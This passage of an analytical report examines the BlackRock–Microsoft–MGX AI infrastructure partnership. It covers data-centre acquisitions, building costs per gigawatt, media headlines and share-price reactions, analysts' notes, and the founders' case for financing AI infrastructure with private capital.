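A second purchase would stretch the terms further. Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that AIP and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy Stack Infrastructure's Asia-Pacific data centres. The sites, in Japan, Australia and Malaysia, were expected to be worth as much as $25 billion. At that value, and with Aligned's $40 billion included, nearly two-fifths of the combined value would be in Asia and Australia, before counting Latin America.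 The United States would probably still have more than half, though AIP's own share of each purchase could change the proportions.

Japan and Australia are OECD members, but Malaysia is not. The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake in Bain’s Singapore-based Bridge* (2026) mentions new American curbs on chip exports to South-east Asia as a difficulty for another data-centre company with sites in Malaysia. A country can be a trading partner of the United States and still face limits on the chips it may buy, and the founders' wording does not make clear how to treat such a country. The founders may not have to decide that question. The Korean journalist 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] 블랙록, 스택 인프라 아·태 데이터센터 인수가 낮추나* relayed a Bloomberg report of 25 November that the buyers were considering a lower offer because the data-centre industry had become more volatile.

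### How much $100 billion would build

In July 2026, BlackRock and Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a project to develop a data-centre campus in El Paso, Texas, with 1 GW of computing capacity, for about $14 billion. Funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% of the campus and Meta will own the rest. The owners expect to start bringing it into use in 2028. They did not mention AIP, so the project serves here only as a guide to costs. At the same cost per gigawatt, $100 billion would build about 7 GW.

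Meta says the $14 billion covers "buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". That list doesn't include servers, so the figure almost certainly excludes them, although they usually cost more than the building in an AI data centre. AIP could build 7 GW only if its tenants brought their own servers, as Meta presumably will in El Paso, and if AIP spent nothing on separate power plants.

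Costs differ somewhat at other projects. Meta expects to spend more than $50 billion on a 5 GW site in Louisiana, according to Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026). At $10 billion per gigawatt, the same $100 billion would build 10 GW, but Reuters did not specify what the Louisiana figure includes.

Seven gigawatts is a lot for one investor, and about 4% of the data-centre capacity that Al Idrissi expected worldwide by 2030. AIP will add less than seven gigawatts if it keeps buying existing companies. At the El Paso cost, the $5 billion set aside for Aligned's growth would pay for about 0.36 GW without borrowing. If the $5 billion is all equity and Aligned borrows in the proportion the founders planned, the total would pay for about 1.2 GW.

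## How the press and the markets reacted

Reporters wrote mostly about the size of the plan. The Financial Times, in text carried by OODA Loop, expected GAIIP to be "one of the biggest investment vehicles ever raised on Wall Street". According to the property news site Bisnow, The Wall Street Journal said it would be BlackRock's largest alternative fund, a type of fund that buys things other than ordinary shares and bonds, such as buildings or power plants. Both newspapers were comparing a target with sums that other funds had already raised. Bloomberg's description, "one of the largest efforts to date", was safer because it would stay true even if the money came in slowly.

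Bloomberg also interviewed Fink, Smith and Ogunlesi. Most other outlets worked from the Financial Times story or the founders' release, and many printed the same quotations, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The New York Times did offer a judgement, calling the plan a "huge bet" that the next AI boom would centre on infrastructure, as Semafor reported. That fairly described what the founders were asking of investors.

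MGX got more attention in Abu Dhabi than in America. The headline *Abu Dhabi's MGX teams up with BlackRock and Microsoft* (Sharma, 2024) put MGX first, while most American headlines named only BlackRock and Microsoft. Semafor was an exception among American outlets, and also reported that some people in the technology industry were drawn to the United Arab Emirates because start-ups could experiment more freely in its special economic zones.

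### Headlines of $30 billion and $100 billion

The earliest headlines used the smaller figure, $30 billion. TechCrunch reported a "$30B AI-focused megafund" at 5:15 pm on 17 September, and CNBC a "more than $30 billion fund" twenty minutes later, according to the news list in Klick Analytics' *Blackrock Inc. (BLK)* (2024). Both followed the Financial Times, as did TheFly's *BlackRock, Microsoft plan $30B fund to invest in AI infrastructure, FT reports*.

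The larger figure, $100 billion, spread once journalists had BlackRock's release, which gave it in the subheading. It appeared that evening in SiliconANGLE's *BlackRock and Microsoft join forces to invest up to $100B* (2024) and in a PYMNTS headline, and the next day in AFP's *Microsoft-BlackRock team to raise $100 bn for AI data centers* (2024). Many outlets that had read the release still chose $30 billion, including Bloomberg, Barron's the next morning, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics in *Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX to back $30bn BlackRock AI infrastructure fund*.

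A headline could accurately use either $30 billion or $100 billion, but the wording around the figures was more likely to mislead. AFP wrote that the companies had teamed up to "raise" as much as $100 billion, which readers could easily take to mean money from investors. TipRanks' *Microsoft and BlackRock to Launch $100B AI Infrastructure Fund* described the whole sum as a fund. ETCentric's *BlackRock Teams with Microsoft to Advance AI Infrastructure* (2024) said that the initial $30 billion could "quickly" grow to about $100 billion, although the founders had set no timetable.

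Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia, Blackstone and the Future of Global AI Infrastructure Investment* was the most misleading report. Its opening sentence says that the investment firm Blackstone is spending $16 billion on AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data-centre company, while BlackRock "puts down $30B". Blackstone and a Canadian pension investor had agreed to buy a working business with more than 800 megawatts of capacity, but BlackRock had only said that it would look for investors. The article also says the partnership planned to raise "$80 billion to $100 billion", but the $80 billion figure does not come from the press release.

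### Share prices

The closing prices of 17 September almost certainly came before the news, so investors first had a full day to respond on the 18th. American stock exchanges close at 4 pm in New York, and the earlier estimate is that the news broke at about 4:08 pm. Varghese's report for Reuters, which already credited the Financial Times, carries the time 4:21 pm, and CNBC discussed the story on "Closing Bell Overtime". Both fit that estimate.

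| | Close, 17 September | Opening price, 18 September | Later on 18 September | Change from the 17th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | $904.52 | $911.81 | $916.87 (during trading) | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | $435.15 | $435.00 | $430.81 (close) | −1.0% |
| Nvidia | $115.59 | $115.89 | $113.37 (close) | −1.9% |

BlackRock's closing price comes from Zacks' *BlackRock (BLK)* (2024), and its prices for the next day come from Klick Analytics. Microsoft's figures come from a market quote embedded in its *FY19 Q3* investor page, and Nvidia's come from Webull's *NASDAQ NVDA*.

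At 2 pm on 18 September, the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by half a percentage point. It was the first cut since 2020, and it affected nearly every share price. Microsoft's and Nvidia's closing prices that day therefore reflect both the cut and any response to GAIIP. BlackRock's price of $916.87 was probably recorded before the cut, because the newest headline that Klick Analytics lists beside it is from 12:21 pm.

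Opening prices are a better guide, because investors had had the night to read about the partnership and the Fed had not yet made its announcement. Microsoft opened 15 cents lower. It had also barely moved the evening before, and at 6:20 pm was trading 35 cents above its close, according to Zacks' *Microsoft (MSFT)* (2024). Nvidia opened 0.3% higher and BlackRock 0.8% higher.

BlackRock's 0.8% rise was well within the normal range for a day's trading, though it could be a response to the news, since the company stood to earn fees from the partnership. Its shares had gained 1.04% on 17 September, before the story was out, and 1.27% on 9 September, when there was no such story. By 20 September they stood at $928.79, 2.7% above their price before the news, but American shares in general had also risen after the rate cut.

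Microsoft's share price is even harder to interpret because the company had just raised its dividend by 10% and authorised a plan to buy back up to $60 billion of its own shares, which tends to support their price. The shares rose 0.88% on the 17th, quite possibly because of these announcements, and part of the next day's fall may have been a reversal of that rise.

The stock market valued Nvidia at $2.78 trillion, and an advisory role in a partnership that did not yet own any buildings was unlikely to change that value much. Shares in some other chip companies, including Broadcom and NXP, also fell on the 18th, but by less than Nvidia's.

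### What analysts said

In a note summarised in TipRanks' *BlackRock AI fund strategic, accretion significant, says Morgan Stanley*, Michael Cyprys of the bank Morgan Stanley wrote that the partnership would be an "impressive" first fund of its kind for BlackRock. He saw it as support for an existing recommendation to hold more of the shares than usual. He estimated that it could add 60 to 80 cents to BlackRock's earnings per share, which were forecast at $49.34 for 2025.

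BlackRock had about 149 million shares at the time, so 60 to 80 cents a share comes to roughly $90 million to $120 million a year. If Cyprys assumed that the partnership would raise its full $30 billion, BlackRock would earn an annual profit equal to 0.3% to 0.4% of the equity. That looks reasonable, because GIP's existing funds paid a little over 1% in management fees, and BlackRock would have to cover salaries, other costs and tax out of any similar fee. The partnership seems to have mattered little to BlackRock's shareholders in the short run, since by this estimate even a fully successful launch would raise earnings by less than 2%. The actual contribution in 2025 must have been far smaller, because the first closing came only that October.

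Some coverage of the launch included other analysts' opinions that were not about the partnership. Kiplinger's *Microsoft, BlackRock Team Up to Invest in AI Infrastructure* gave average price targets of $502.15 for Microsoft and $936.35 for BlackRock, then quoted two analysts at the research firm CFRA. Angelo Zino's note on Microsoft was about the buyback and the dividend, and Cathy Seifert's note on BlackRock dated from 15 July, two months before the launch. TipRanks likewise reported that analysts were encouraged by Microsoft's payments to shareholders. A hurried reader of either article could have concluded that Wall Street approved of GAIIP, when only Cyprys had assessed it.

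### The founders' case for private capital

Fink and Smith made an argument for the partnership in the release and in their Bloomberg interviews. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The world needs to spend trillions of dollars on AI infrastructure.
2. No single company or government can finance that much.
3. Pension funds and insurers have the money and want long-term assets of this kind.
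4. So private investors should pool their money and pay for it.

Fink told Bloomberg that building data centres globally would take "multi-trillions of dollars to finance". The obvious doubt was whether enough people would pay for AI to justify that sum. Semafor paired its report on the launch with a warning from The Economist's *What are the threats to the $1 trillion artificial intelligence boom*, published that summer, before the launch. The article lists a power shortage and heavy dependence on Nvidia among the dangers to the boom, but names "waning demand" as the biggest.

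In June 2024 the bank Goldman Sachs and the venture-capital firm Sequoia had both questioned whether AI tools were useful enough to justify what technology companies were spending. The Economist reasoned that if profits from AI did not appear, those companies could cut their spending, leaving their suppliers with too much capacity after they had built factories and taken on higher fixed costs. The magazine was referring to some 60 makers of chips, servers, cooling systems and similar equipment, but the danger applies at least as much to data-centre owners, because they need tenants for many years, while a server maker is paid on delivery. GAIIP's founders also planned to borrow, so they would have interest to pay throughout those years.

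Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, had given the standard reply on a results call that July, saying that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. That may well be right for Alphabet. If it runs short of data centres, it could lose cloud customers to Microsoft or Amazon for years, whereas an empty building would cost it only money. A pension fund would share in the cost of building too much but has no cloud customers to lose, so it should want better evidence of demand before it invests.

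So far, demand for data centres has grown much faster than most people expected. Two days after the launch, Struta (2024) reported S&P Global's forecast that five hyperscalers (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) would make more than $1 trillion in capital investments from 2024 to 2027. By April 2026, five hyperscalers, presumably the same ones, had raised their combined yearly spending from $234 billion in 2024 to a planned $677 billion in 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. *Silicon ceiling*, apparently a later version of that article, puts the 2026 figure above $750 billion.

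With the lower figure, spending in 2024 and 2026 alone totals $911 billion. Even if the companies had spent no more in 2025 than in 2024, the total would reach about $1.15 trillion by the end of 2026, with a year of the forecast left. Fink's "multi-trillions" now looks like a realistic estimate of what companies are willing to spend.

In 2024 the magazine had feared that makers of chips, servers and other equipment would build too much. By 2026 it reported that they were expanding too slowly, having raised their investment by only 45% while the hyperscalers raised theirs by 190%.

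The spending shows what technology companies expect to sell, however, and does not settle whether the demand will be there. A data centre built in 2026 has to earn rent well into the 2030s, and its tenants can pay only if their own customers keep paying for AI. Goldman (2025) reported in *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* that in October 2025 Fink rejected talk of an AI bubble. BlackRock and its partners agreed to buy Aligned around the time he said this, so he could hardly have said there was a bubble.

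### Could one company have paid?

The figures that support Fink also weaken Smith's part of the argument. No company could finance several trillion dollars by itself, but some could finance the $100 billion that GAIIP hoped to invest. The five hyperscalers will spend $677 billion in 2026, an average of $135 billion each. At that average rate, a company would spend as much as GAIIP's whole planned investment in about nine months.

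Microsoft could probably have managed it in 2024 too, over a somewhat longer period. TipRanks reported that it made $19 billion of capital investments in the quarter that ended that June, so at the same pace it would have spent $100 billion in about sixteen months. In the week of the launch, it also authorised a $60 billion share buyback, twice the partnership's equity target. Microsoft could take years to complete the buyback or stop it at any time, but its ability to plan one that large shows that running out of cash was not its reason for seeking partners.

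Governments can also finance more than Smith allowed. The American government spends over $6 trillion a year and can borrow more cheaply than any data-centre company. Congress could have funded $100 billion of buildings. There are good reasons not to, but Smith would have needed to give them.

Struta gave a better explanation of Microsoft's interest, which was that financial partners would let it share risk, build faster and take some pressure off its balance sheet. The large technology companies were paying for much of their construction out of profits, but they were also borrowing more. Meta had sold $10.5 billion of bonds that year, its largest issue ever, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $7.5 billion. Microsoft could easily have sold bonds too, but it would have had to repay them even if it no longer needed the data centres. If GAIIP owned the buildings, its investors and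 lenders would carry part of that risk.

How much risk the owners carried would depend on the leases. A long lease would have limited benefits for Microsoft, because American accounting rules make tenants record most long leases as debts once they begin, and Microsoft would have to keep paying rent even if it no longer wanted the space. A short lease would let Microsoft leave sooner, but the owners would then have to find another tenant, perhaps while other companies were also giving up space.

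Fink's claim that pension funds and insurers want such assets depends partly on the length of the lease. Bisnow described these investors as major backers of the data-centre industry, with a tolerance for "longer investment timelines and narrower returns". A building that Microsoft had promised to rent for fifteen years would suit them well, because the income would be nearly as dependable as a Microsoft bond's. With a five-year lease, the income from the sixth year would depend on what AI companies needed by then, and a pension fund would be right to ask for a much higher return.
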